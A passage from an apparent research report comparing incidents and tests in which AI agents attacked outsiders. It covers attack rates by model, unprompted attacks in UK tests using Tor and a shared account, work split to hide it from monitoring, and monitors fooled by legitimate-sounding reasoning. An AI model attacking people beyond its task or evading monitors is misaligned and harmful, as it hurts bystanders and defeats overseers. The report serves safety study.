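| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

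GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it found no way to succeed. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when they reached the limit on how much text the model could process.

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked because it correctly believed that nobody would suffer, since it stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

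The challenges measure willingness to attack outsiders and don't involve recruiting other agents or sharing accounts with them. They are still relevant to the wider question, because an agent willing to deceive a stranger to finish a task would probably be no more reluctant to deceive an AI.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What people decided | Did other AIs comply? | Did an AI start it? | Did using others add harm? |
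|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | The aim and the victims | Yes, subagents did the parts they received | No | Probably, since splitting the work hid it from monitoring |
| October 2026 swarm | The aim and the victims | Yes, if one agent directed the others | No | Probably through speed, but nobody has compared it with one agent |
| Agents on Discord | Most of the requests | Yes, some took up unsafe practices from others | Rarely | Not measured |
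| UK tests | The challenge | Later agents used the account, but coding assistants apparently didn't obey | Yes | Little, as far as anyone knows |

The clearest damage to outsiders in these four cases came from agents that people had directed to cause it. This may be partly because criminals choose victims with something worth stealing, while the agents in the UK tests were trying to get a piece of data in a simulated network and attacked real people only as a means of getting it. The Institute also stopped its agents within an hour of the alert. So the small amount of harm in the unprompted case doesn't show that agents acting on their own initiative are less dangerous.

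The cases also differ in how tightly anyone controlled the agents. GTG-1002's subagents had an orchestrator and fixed assignments. The agents that shared a GitHub account had neither, and probably never discussed who was in charge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fall in between, because they accepted assignments from leaders who had no authority over them. So far, most evidence of initiative comes from agents that cooperated loosely, while a person set up most of the groups that were closely controlled. An AI that started such a scheme itself and ran it as tightly as GTG-1002 ran its subagents would be more serious than any of these cases.

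### Unseen cases and missing safeguards

Incident reports can show that something is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) records that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Nobody can calculate a rate from this count without knowing how many agents were at work in those months. A rise could also mean that more people are looking for incidents. The Institute's figure of 10 runs out of 122 does have a known total, but the runs come from one challenge, some had a faulty set-up, and agents influenced each other.

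Small changes to an agent's set-up can have a large effect on what it does. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the Hugging Face attack, in which stuck agents asked for help. Agents posted such requests when their configuration listed the message board. When it listed a mirror (a server that holds copies of files), none of 70 agents posted anything. Whether an agent contacts others may therefore depend heavily on what it notices, and we can't tell from a single incident how many other agents would have done the same given the same opportunity.

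Many cases probably go unseen. The Institute discovered its own case because an agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. This set off a general security alarm on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. The agents that shared an account didn't trigger the alarm, and the Institute learned about them only when it reviewed the other runs. iTnews reports that the Institute has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. A company or criminal that keeps no transcripts can't check this way, and a developer can't see what people do with an openly available model on their own machines.

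Even a monitor that reads everything an agent writes may miss the problem. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged a similar incident during its own tests, because Mythos 5's reasoning made the attack sound legitimate. A group of agents could make this worse if they repeated one another's justifications.

Reports of this kind also provide little evidence of how the agents would have behaved with normal safeguards in place. The Institute had switched off the cybersecurity filters, as OpenAI had for its own test, and no customer can use the models in that form. GTG-1002 got past the protections that Anthropic applied to its users by splitting up the work, but humans planned that operation. The agents that acted on their own had few safeguards to overcome.

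Agents may not behave better outside a test, because even there they may believe that their targets are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, in 0.76% of its internal use of a model, the model's reasoning showed signs that it believed it was in a simulation. That is a small share, but of a very large number of tasks. All eight models in Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 challenges ran without cybersecurity filters, so how far Mythos 5's rate of 60% would fall with them is still unknown. Rerunning the challenges with the filters on would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out.
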